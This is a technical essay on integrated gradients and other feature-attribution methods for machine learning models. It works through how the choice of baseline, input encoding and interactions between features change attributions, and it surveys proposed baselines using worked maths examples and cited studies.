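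By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because a polynomial can have any slope at the input and still match any predictions at finitely many other points. It becomes informative if we know bounds on the degree and coefficients. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth is bounded. In the unbounded cases, any finite number of these explanations is still uninformative.

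The argument extends to IG with a fixed baseline. With two or more features, a random sample of points almost surely misses the line from the baseline to the input. We can then alter a differentiable model near that line, keeping its output the same at the input and at every sampled point, so that IG gives any attributions we choose, at least for features whose values differ from the baseline.

This standard covers only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An explanation might still make some models much less probable, a case Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. They are concerned with legal and safety-critical decisions, where people rely on the conclusions.

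For IG we can say how much a limit on curvature helps. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Dividing feature $i$'s attribution by its change from the baseline gives its average slope along the line, and this average differs from the slope at the input by at most half of $\beta$ times the length of the line:

$$\left| \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{x_i - x_i'} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) \right| \le \frac{\beta\,\|x - x'\|}{2}.$$

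For $F = x + 0.1x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the attribution is 1.1. The slope at the input must therefore be between 1.0 and 1.2, and it is 1.2. The average slope has the same sign as the slope at the input whenever its size exceeds the right-hand side of the bound. With thousands of pixels, however, the distance from a black image to a photograph is large, so the bound will seldom be tight enough to determine the sign.

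ReLU networks without bias terms are another exception. For these networks, as the previous section showed, dividing a single IG attribution with a zero baseline by the feature values gives the exact gradient at the input. The construction in the table fails because a network without biases cannot change slope at 0.9.

Srinivas and Fleuret had found the same exception in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). They asked whether an attribution could be complete and also stay constant within each region where a piecewise linear model is linear. Their version of completeness requires only that the attribution and the input together determine the output. In each region the model has the form $w \cdot x + b$, which has one more parameter than there are features, so an attribution with one number per feature cannot in general meet both conditions. If the network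 has no biases, $b$ is zero and the gradient $w$ meets both. Most networks have biases, so such an attribution for them must fail one of the two conditions.

### Slopes and differences

Another reply is that Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to credit a feature even where the output has saturated, as in $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, not to measure a local slope. In the spurious features task, that credit would count as an error.

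Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) make this reply precise in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight popular methods, including IG, each fit a simple model to the original one over some neighbourhood. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the fit. For the plain gradient, the neighbourhood shrinks to the input. For IG with a zero baseline, the neighbourhood is the whole line from zero to the input, and IG finds the linear model whose gradient best matches the original model's gradient along that line. In the running example, this linear model is $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2$. It reproduces the total change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ but has only a third of the true slope at $(1,1)$.

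Their "no free lunch" theorem generalizes the example. However well a simple model fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least the distance from the original model to the class of simple models. This is unsurprising, since a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, but it means the "best" explanation is undefined until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

The reply shows that IG does not fail at its own task, but many users want to use it for a different one. Someone who wants to know what a watermark contributed can use the same image without the watermark as the baseline. The attributions of the watermark's pixels then sum to the difference in output between the two images, though running the model on both images would give the same total. Someone who wants to know what happens if the watermark becomes slightly fainter needs a local method. Günther and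 colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses SHAP values to predict what would happen if a treatment changed one of the patient's measurements. The values do not support such predictions without further assumptions.

### Recourse and robustness

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust, even with full access to the model. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a user can change the output by some useful amount by moving their features at most a distance $\delta$, the vector of attributions points in a direction that achieves this. It is *robust* if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar explanations.

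The model $x^2$ shows why. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move a distance of up to 2. Below $-3/4$ only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above $3/4$ only moving right works, so it must be positive. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user at that point gets no direction from it even though moving either way would work.

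IG is continuous in their one-feature examples, so it fails to provide recourse. For $e^{-x^2}$ with baseline 0, the attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. A user who wants a lower output and starts far to the right should move further right, but the attribution points left. Reversing the sign does not fix this, because the attribution is the same at $x$ and $-x$ while the required directions are opposite. If a negative attribution is read as "this feature lowered the output" instead of "reduce this feature", users on the left are pointed the wrong way.

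Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, because a person who asks how to change a decision needs a direction that works. They also suggest returning the set of all useful directions instead of a single one, so that the attribution doesn't have to jump between them. An attribution can be robust and provide recourse when the acceptable inputs form a convex region, because each person then has a unique nearest acceptable point that moves continuously with their input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few neural networks would.

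### Changing the axioms

If completeness and linearity lead to these failures, one could drop them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that when a model has little curvature, completeness, linearity, dummy and a continuity condition force the attributions to be close to the gradient times the change from the baseline. The continuity condition requires that a small change in the model's outputs cause only a proportionally small change in its attributions. IG violates this condition, as the rapid ripple in the previous section showed, so the theorem does not cover IG, but the curvature bound above leads directly to a similar conclusion for it. Neither result shows that the methods agree on strongly curved models.

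They keep linearity and replace the other axioms with a construction. First they choose attributions for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They then approximate any continuous model by a weighted sum of such boxes and add up the attributions. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice leads to

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 F(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 F(y, x_2)\,dy,$$

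so each feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies. For the running example at $(1,1)$ this gives $(1/2, 1/3)$, which does not sum to the output change of 1. Other choices for the boxes give other methods, so the user now has to choose a weighting of the input space instead of a baseline and a path.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this method because it lacks completeness, but a single attribution still does not determine the local slope. Adding $-2(x_1-1)(3x_1-1)$ to the running example changes feature 1's slope at the input $(1,1)$ from 2 to $-2$. Both attributions and the output at that input stay the same, because the added term is zero at $x_1 = 1$ and averages to zero between 0 and 1.

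In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) instead challenge the assumption that the baseline has weight outside the input's neighbourhood. They perturb features with random noise centred on the input and measure how much the variance of the output falls when a feature returns to its actual value. They average this reduction over subsets of the other features, as the Shapley value does. If the noise is narrow, changing the model far from the input has almost no effect on the attributions. In their experiments the method outperformed SHAP and LIME, but they did not compare it with IG.

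For a linear model with coefficient $w_i$ and noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, the attribution to feature $i$ is $-w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. This is zero exactly when the model ignores the feature, which suits the spurious features task. But coefficients of 3 and $-3$ give the same result, so a loan applicant would learn that income matters but not whether a higher income would help or hurt the application.

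## How the baseline changes an attribution

Suppose we keep the model $F = x_1^2x_2$, the input $(1,1)$ and the straight-line path, and change only feature 2's baseline value, from 0 to $-1$. The output at the baseline $(0,-1)$ is still 0, so there is still one unit to divide. On the new line feature 1 equals $t$ and feature 2 equals $2t - 1$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2t(2t-1)\,dt = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \frac{2}{3}.$$

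The attributions from $(0,0)$ were $(2/3, 1/3)$, so the ranking has reversed. Feature 2 is negative on the first half of the new line, where raising feature 1 lowers the output. That half contributes $-1/12$ to feature 1's attribution and the second half contributes $5/12$, for a total of $1/3$. The partial derivative with respect to feature 2 takes the same values as before, but feature 2 changes by twice as much, so its attribution doubles to $2/3$.

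In fact the output is 0 at every baseline of the form $(0, c)$, and the attributions from there are $\left(\tfrac{2+c}{3}, \tfrac{1-c}{3}\right)$.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −5) | 0 | −1 | 2 |

By choosing $c$, we can make the two attributions any pair of numbers that sum to 1. Completeness holds in every row, so checking it doesn't reveal this dependence on the baseline, and neither does checking that the model's output at the baseline is neutral.

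### The role of interactions

A quadratic model shows where the effect comes from. Let $F = b\cdot x + \tfrac12\,x\cdot Hx$, where $H$ is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives. The gradient $b + Hx$ changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so its average is its value at the midpoint, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\left(b_i + \tfrac12\,[H(x + x')]_i\right).$$

The baseline value of another feature $j$ enters this formula only through $H_{ij}$, which measures the interaction between the two features. Raising $x_j'$ by one unit changes feature $i$'s attribution by $\tfrac12H_{ij}(x_i - x_i')$. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where $H_{12} = 1$, the attributions are $(1/2, 1/2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with baseline $(0,-1)$.

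For any smooth model, differentiating the IG formula with respect to $x_j'$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j'} = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

In the running example this is $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,2t\,dt = 1/3$, which matches the step between the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ in the table. The factor $1-t$ gives the most weight to interactions near the baseline. With a black baseline, these are interactions at very dark images.

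Attributions depend on the baseline even in a model without interactions, but each feature's attribution depends only on its own baseline value. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make this point with a linear model $\sum_i w_ix_i$. Feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which reduces to $w_ix_i$ when the baseline is zero. For $\tfrac23x_1 + \tfrac13x_2$ at $(1,1)$, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0,-1)$ changes the attributions from $(2/3,1/3)$ to $(2/3,2/3)$, so feature 1 is no longer the more important feature even though its own attribution is unchanged.

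### The blind spot

IG multiplies each feature's average slope by $x_i - x_i'$, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. In the first row of the table, feature 2 is 1 in both the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Features close to their baseline values also get small attributions, because an attribution cannot exceed the feature's change times its steepest slope on the line.

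*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that predicts medical risk partly from blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, IG gives blood sugar no importance, even though a level of 0 would be fatal. Similarly, in images, IG with a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the similar case of a model identifying a blackbird. With a white baseline, IG misses white pixels instead.

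A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution. This is reasonable when the black regions of an image are empty background, because missing information shouldn't look important. But in an image of a killer whale, black is part of what the animal looks like, so black pixels can matter. A pixel's value alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation and the method of multiplying the gradient by the input both compare the input with zero, even though the user never chooses a baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that such methods automatically give a zero input zero attribution, even when the zero matters to the prediction.

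### Shifting the data

What zero means depends on how the data are stored. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a well-known criticism on this fact. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to compensate. If the shift adds a vector $m$ to every input, a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$ gets the new bias

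$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m .$$

The neuron's activation on the shifted image is then the same as before, and so are all later activations. The two networks differ only in these biases, and their outputs and gradients are identical on corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should explain both networks in the same way, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

The plain gradient passes the test. IG's result depends on the baseline:

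| Shift added to every image | IG, black baseline | IG, all-zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant for every pixel | Same attributions | Different attributions |
| A picture of a checkered box | Different | Different |
| A faint drawing of a cat | Different | Different |

"Black" here means a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the dataset. For the cat, they chose the shift so that the gradient times the input would show a cat for one particular digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The IG maps with both baselines then also showed a cat as the explanation of a handwritten digit.

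A change of variables explains all these results. Write $F_m$ for the adjusted model, so that $F_m(x + m) = F(x)$. If we shift the input but use the baseline $x'$ in the new encoding, then

$$\mathrm{IG}(x + m,\; x',\; F_m) = \mathrm{IG}(x,\; x' - m,\; F) .$$

Using the adjusted network with baseline $x'$ is thus the same as using the original network with baseline $x' - m$. When $m$ is $-1$ everywhere, an all-zero baseline in the new encoding corresponds to an image of all ones in the old one, which is white. The test therefore compared a black baseline with a white one, and we should expect their attributions to differ. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset stays black under a uniform shift, because that value shifts by the same amount. When the shift is an image of a cat, no uniform baseline can match it at every pixel. In the original encoding, the baseline for that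 test was a uniform image with the cat subtracted from it, and the cat in the attribution map comes from the difference between the digit's background and this baseline.

In the running example, if we store feature 2 as $y_2 = x_2 + 1$, the model becomes $x_1^2(y_2 - 1)$ and the input becomes $(1,2)$. The original baseline $(0,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$, which gives the same attributions as before, $(2/3,1/3)$. If we keep $(0,0)$ as the baseline instead, the attributions are $(1/3,2/3)$, because $(0,0)$ in the new encoding is $(0,-1)$ in the old one.

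IG passes the test for every constant shift if the baseline shifts with the data. This is a special case of affine scale invariance, which Sun and Sundararajan proved for straight-line paths in 2011. Tan (2022) made a similar argument in reply to Kindermans and colleagues in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, pointing out that their black baseline had moved with the data while their zero baseline had not. He recovered the original explanation after a uniform shift by moving the zero baseline too. He also reports that this fails for a cross-shaped shift. That failure cannot come from IG itself, since the change of variables works for any vector $m$. If the attributions differed, either the adjusted network did not compensate exactly or the baseline did not receive the same shift.

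A baseline computed from the data changes along with the data. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* explains predicted house prices in New Taipei City by comparing each house with the average house. Normalizing the six features changes the average in the same way as it changes each house's values, and the attributions were identical before and after normalization.

The criticism therefore shows that "we used a zero baseline" is an incomplete description unless the reader knows the encoding, and that someone who controls the encoding can make a baseline that looks fixed represent almost any input. It doesn't show that IG is inconsistent. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice the equivalent in a model of audio or text. They also acknowledge that normalizing the data before attribution would undo the shifts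 they used.

### Small changes with large effects

One might hope that a slightly different input or baseline gives slightly different attributions. The usual way to make this precise is *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that the attributions change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Lundstrom and colleagues show that IG can lack this property for ReLU networks. Their example is

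$$F = \max(x_2 - x_1,\; x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 - x_2|$$

with baseline $(0,0)$. At the input $(1, 1 + \varepsilon)$, feature 2 is ahead all along the line, and the attributions are $(-1, 1+\varepsilon)$. At $(1, 1-\varepsilon)$, feature 1 is ahead, and they are $(1, -1+\varepsilon)$. The output is $\varepsilon$ both times. However small we make $\varepsilon$, feature 1's attribution jumps by 2 between the two inputs.

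A small change in the baseline can cause the same jump. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the straight-line path, which only flips the signs of the attributions, so whatever holds for the input also holds for the baseline. With the input fixed at $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,\varepsilon)$ gives the attributions $(-1, 1-\varepsilon)$, and the baseline $(0,-\varepsilon)$ gives $(1, -1-\varepsilon)$.

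For smooth models, Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound. If the partial derivative for feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feature's values span a range of length $r_i$, then feature $i$'s attribution changes by at most

$$M + \frac{r_i L}{2}$$

per unit of change in the input. The first term covers the change in how far the feature travels, and the second covers the change in the slopes along the way. For feature 1 in the running example, with both features between 0 and 1, $M$ is 2 and $L$ is about 3.24, so the bound is about 3.6. The attribution from $(0,0)$ is $\tfrac23x_1^2x_2$, which never changes faster than about 1.5 per unit, so the bound is safe but loose.

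The jump occurs in a ReLU network only when the line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink for some distance, which is rare if the network has biases and the baseline is arbitrary. Crossing kinks at isolated points does not cause a jump, because moving the line slightly only moves the crossings. In a network without biases, like the example above, IG from a zero baseline equals the gradient times the input, so it jumps wherever the gradient of an active feature does. Zero is then the worst baseline for stability, because every kink passes through it.

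### Evidence from a system with known equations

In most applications nobody knows the right attribution, so when two baselines give different attributions, it is hard to tell whether the difference reflects the model or an error. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations derived from a simplified model of convection that became the standard example of chaos. The state $(x, y, z)$ traces a butterfly-shaped figure with two lobes, circling in one for a while before crossing to the other.

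The formula above applies directly to the equation for $z$, which is already quadratic and gives its rate of change as $xy - \tfrac83z$. Take a state with $x = y = 10$ and a baseline with the same $z$. If the baseline has $x = y = 0$, $x$ and $y$ each receive an attribution of 50. If it has $x = y = -10$, the mirror image in the other lobe, they each receive 0, because the product $xy$ is 100 at both ends. This dependence on the baseline cannot be a training error, because no network is involved.

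Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). They then applied IG with two baselines and added up the absolute attributions over the three forecast variables:

- With the mean state as the baseline, the two lobes looked roughly alike. All three variables had little importance near the centre of the figure, where the baseline lies.
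- With an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, the symmetry disappeared. Importance was close to zero near that edge and grew towards the centre and the right lobe, where the variables differ most from the baseline.

They say that "neither picture is wrong", but warn that a variable may seem important only because it is far from its baseline value. Both pictures have the blind spot, but in different places because their baselines differ.

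The known equations also made it possible to check the attributions. Exact derivatives from the physics replaced the network's gradients in the IG formula, which gave a reference for IG. Across method families, attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the same kind of method (excluding one variant of relevance propagation), but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference. IG therefore approximated its own target well, and that target depends on the baseline. Agreement was poorest inside the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities.

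The example also shows that a conventional all-zero baseline may represent a state that never occurs. In the original coordinates, it is an equilibrium that the chaotic trajectory never visits. After standardization, it is the mean state, which the trajectory may never visit either.

### A signal with no natural zero

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out that no condition of the heart produces an electrocardiogram that is zero throughout. Their baseline is a recording made while sitting, because cardiologists also compare a recording with a resting one. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and explained a network that recognizes the activity with 98.5% accuracy.

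This raises a problem that images with a uniform baseline don't have, because two recordings can start at different points of the heartbeat. If a peak in one lines up with a flat stretch in the other, $x_i - x_i'$ is large for reasons unrelated to exercise. Getnet and colleagues show two segments from running whose attributions were inconsistent because the segments were offset differently from the same baseline. To correct this, they slide the resting signal through one heartbeat and keep the position where its inner product with the target is largest in absolute value.

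With the aligned baseline, the highest attributions fell around the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the main spike of each heartbeat. The spike itself, called the QRS complex, consistently scored low. Getnet and colleagues explain this by the spike's robustness to exercise and movement, which is plausible, but the aligned baseline would have a similar effect. The spike is the largest part of the signal, so the inner product of the input and the baseline is usually greatest when their spikes coincide. The two then differ little at the spike, and attributions there would be low even if the network relied on the spike's presence. The study did not test a zero baseline, so it supports the argument that zero is a poor reference for a heartbeat but does not show how much the choice of baseline changed the conclusions.

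### The baseline as part of the question

Many researchers think an attribution should change with the baseline, because each baseline sets up a different comparison and so calls for a different explanation.

Mamalakis and colleagues give the most developed example. They trained a network on climate simulations to take a map of one year's temperatures and estimate the average global temperature, leaving out natural year-to-year variation. For a simulated map of 2022 the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with IG from four baselines:

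| Baseline | Network's output | Difference to explain | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mid-latitude land and oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | The North Pacific and Southern Oceans |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern and North Pacific Oceans |

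The first row explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, and its attributions point to the warm latitudes. The second explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The two results are consistent even though the Himalayas matter a great deal for the second question and little for the first. In the third row, IG did not highlight the simulated 2025's strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, which suggests that the network had learned to treat El Niño as natural variation.

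Deep SHAP, an approximation of the Shapley value, gave almost identical maps when it used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, since a disagreement may come from the baselines rather than the methods. They add that geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, go further and allow any baseline, provided that the user reads the attribution as explaining a difference between two outputs. They compare an attribution to a car's speed, which only has meaning relative to something else. They reject the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline with an output near zero, because an object detector given a black image still returns box coordinates, which have no reason to be zero. The running example gives another reason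 to doubt that the advice is enough to choose a baseline, since all the baselines in the first table satisfy it.

I find the defence convincing as a reply to the charge that IG is arbitrary, but asking "why 1 and not 0?" does not identify a baseline. The model outputs 0 at infinitely many inputs, and together these give every possible division of the credit. The user has to name a particular alternative input, which a climate scientist can do easily. But someone who asks why a classifier labelled an image "goldfinch" usually has no other image in mind, and the defence provides no way to choose one. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that a single uninformative baseline should suffice for classification, because the classes already supply the contrast. But that contrast is between outputs, and the reversal in the running example occurs with both the output and the contrast fixed.

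Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value can divide the output difference among the input features in different ways, so the choice of baseline alone does not determine the attributions.

The defence that different baselines represent different questions is weaker when similar questions have very different answers. For $|x_1 - x_2|$ at the input $(1,1)$, changing the baseline from $(0, 0.001)$ to $(0, -0.001)$ reverses the sign of each feature's attribution. Any user would consider these the same question, so the defence can't explain the reversal.

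## Ways of choosing the baseline

Before using IG, we have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, because a pixel always has some value, whereas a player in game theory can be left out of a team. Every proposed baseline defines absence, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, and the definitions bring in different assumptions.

### Fixed inputs

| Baseline | Construction | Meaning of "absent" | Known failure |
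|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Set every feature to 0 | The number 0 | Zero may be informative, like a blood sugar of 0 |
| Mean | Average each feature over the data | An ordinary value | The average of many inputs may resemble none of them |
| Blurred | Blur the image heavily | Loss of detail | Plain areas barely change, so they get little attribution |
| Noise | Draw each pixel at random | An arbitrary value | Some pixels land near their true values by chance |
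| Most distant | Move each pixel to the further end of its range | The opposite value | The baseline still shows the outlines of the image |

Cui and Fan defend the all-zero image by arguing that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, whose implicit reference is 0. Their argument depends on how the input is encoded. Many image networks receive pixel values with the average colour already subtracted, so an all-zero input to them is a dull grey, not black. The zero embedding used for text does not correspond to any word.

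The most distant baseline differs from the input by at least half the range at every pixel, so no pixel gets zero attribution merely because it equals its baseline value. But this baseline carries a lot of information about the original image, and it is unstable. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.49 gets the baseline 1 and a pixel of 0.51 gets the baseline 0. In a model that adds up brightness, their attributions are $-0.51$ and $0.51$.

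Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, argue that fixed baselines add assumptions that are not in the model. Using a black baseline assumes that dark pixels matter little, and using a blurred one assumes the same of smooth areas. In their examples with deliberately corrupted photographs, IG with a black baseline missed the dark hull of a boat after a change in brightness or saturation, and a blurred baseline produced no meaningful map when the photograph was itself blurry. They also warn that a network trained on blurred copies of images can be at least as confident about the blurred baseline as about the photograph, in which case, by completeness, the attributions sum to zero or less.

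### Distributions of inputs

Someone who doesn't know a pixel's value has no reason to assume that it is 0. Erion and colleagues instead assume that the missing values come from a distribution $D$ of possible inputs, and average IG over baselines $X'$ drawn from it. Their method is called *expected gradients*:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D,\; t \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - X_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(X' + t(x - X')\big)\right].$$

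The second form can be estimated by drawing a new baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input for each gradient evaluation, then averaging the results. For the same number of evaluations, the total is further from its exact value than with a single baseline.

Lundstrom and colleagues worked out which axioms survive. Linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance carry over directly, provided that $D$ does not depend on the model and that a change of units also applies to $D$. The others need new wording:

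- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(X')]$, the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines.
- *Symmetry-preserving.* If swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$, the two get equal attributions whenever $X_i'$ and $X_j'$ are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of $X'$ unchanged.
- *Sensitivity(a).* If the baselines differ from the input only in feature $i$, and $F(x) \neq \mathbb{E}[F(X')]$, feature $i$ gets a non-zero attribution.
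- *Non-decreasing positivity.* No attribution is negative if $F$ never falls along any monotone path from any possible baseline to the input.

Exchangeability is a stronger condition than having the same distribution. Suppose the baseline is $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ or $(2,0)$, each with probability 1/3. Both features are then equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, but they are not exchangeable, because $(1,2)$ can occur and $(2,1)$ cannot. For the symmetric model $x_1x_2(x_1+x_2)$ at the input $(0,0)$, expected gradients gives the two features different attributions, $-8/9$ and $-10/9$.

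A single baseline is a distribution with all its weight on one point, so expected gradients includes every earlier choice and adds many more. In the running example $F = x_1^2x_2$ with input $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,c)$ gives the attributions $\left(\tfrac{2+c}{3}, \tfrac{1-c}{3}\right)$. These are linear in $c$, so if $c$ is random, the expected attributions depend only on its mean. A distribution with mean $0$ gives $(2/3,1/3)$ and one with mean $-1$ gives $(1/3,2/3)$, so the ranking of the two features reverses, as it does with single baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also raises the question of whether using a distribution has "simply postponed the problem" of choosing a baseline.

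Averaging over baselines doesn't always remove the blind spot either. In a linear model $\sum_i w_ix_i$, expected gradients gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i'])$, which is zero when the feature equals its average baseline value. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline. In a linear model, mid-grey pixels then get zero attribution.

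A Gaussian distribution centred on the input has a worse problem, because the average baseline is then the input itself and every feature in a linear model gets zero attribution. In a nonlinear model, the attributions reflect only the model's curvature. If the noise in the running example is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the attributions are $(-\sigma^2, 0)$, although raising either feature raises the output at $(1,1)$. In practice, the software also cuts off the noise at the ends of the pixel range, which shifts the average baseline and adds further attributions.

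The most common choice for $D$ is the training data. An absent feature then takes its value from a randomly chosen example, and the attributions explain why the output differs from the average output over the data. Each baseline is a real input, but the points between it and the input being explained are not, and for photographs they look like double exposures. A narrower distribution compares the input with a more specific set of examples. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics by Bardhan and colleagues, who averaged over background events, which are the collisions a detector records other than the ones physicists are looking for. This gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

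### Neutral predictions

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, starts from the output instead of the input. An attribution should explain why the model predicts $F(x)$ rather than a neutral value $f_0$, the best prediction without any information about the case. This is the average outcome for regression and the overall frequency of each class for classification.

In a nonlinear model, many inputs usually share the output $f_0$, forming a *level set*. Using any of them as the baseline gives the same total attribution, but the split between features can differ. Suppose the features in the running example are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the model's average prediction equals the average outcome. Then $f_0 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac16$, and the neutral inputs are the points of the curve $x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac16$. One end of the curve, $(1, \tfrac16)$,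 differs from the input $(1,1)$ only in feature 2, so feature 2 gets the entire difference of $\tfrac56$. The other end, about $(0.41, 1)$, differs only in feature 1, so feature 1 gets all of it.

Hentschel therefore averages IG over the whole level set, giving each neutral input the weight it has in the data:

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X') \,\big|\, F(X') = f_0\big].$$

Few observed inputs have exactly the neutral prediction $f_0$, so the method weights each observed input by how close its prediction is to $f_0$, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$. This requires no model of how the features are distributed.

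For the running example, we can calculate the results exactly and compare them with other choices:

| Reference | Total to divide | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Mean input, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.583 | 0.292 |
| All inputs (expected gradients) | 0.833 | 0.528 | 0.306 |
| Neutral inputs, weighted by the data | 0.833 | 0.484 | 0.349 |
| Neutral input closest to the mean, (0.56, 0.53) | 0.833 | 0.541 | 0.293 |

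The prediction for the mean input generally differs from the mean prediction, so the mean input is not a neutral baseline. Hentschel reserves the last row for cases where someone has to show a single baseline, such as audits, and warns that this baseline may lie in a region with no data.

Hentschel describes the other rows as biased estimates of the fourth. Expected gradients has the right total but divides it differently, while the mean input also gets the total wrong. "Bias" here means distance from Hentschel's own target, so someone who wants to compare an applicant with a randomly chosen applicant would regard expected gradients as correct. The user must also choose a population, because "no information about the case" still presupposes a group that the case belongs to. For example, the average outcome among loan applicants differs from the average among all adults.

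The method keeps the completeness of IG but not its linearity, because the neutral inputs depend on the model, although Hentschel writes that it inherits IG's axiomatic properties. For the same uniform features and the input $(1,1)$, the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(0, 2/3)$ for the model $x_2^2$, so linearity would require $(1/2, 2/3)$ for their sum. But the neutral inputs for $x_1 + x_2^2$ lie on the curve where the sum is $5/6$, and averaging over them gives $(4/9, 13/18)$. Both pairs add up to $7/6$. The model has no interactions, so a different path would not restore linearity.

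### Maximum entropy

A neutral output can also be defined as one with *maximum entropy*, which for a classifier means equal probabilities for all classes. Tan, whose defence of IG against the shifting test is described in the previous section, defines "no information" this way.

The two notions of neutrality can give total attributions with opposite signs. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives one patient a 10% probability of having it. The patient's features raised the log-odds by 2.4 relative to the 1% base rate, but lowered the log-odds by 2.2 relative to 50%. A doctor would probably want the comparison with the base rate, since doctors don't start by assuming that half of all patients are ill.

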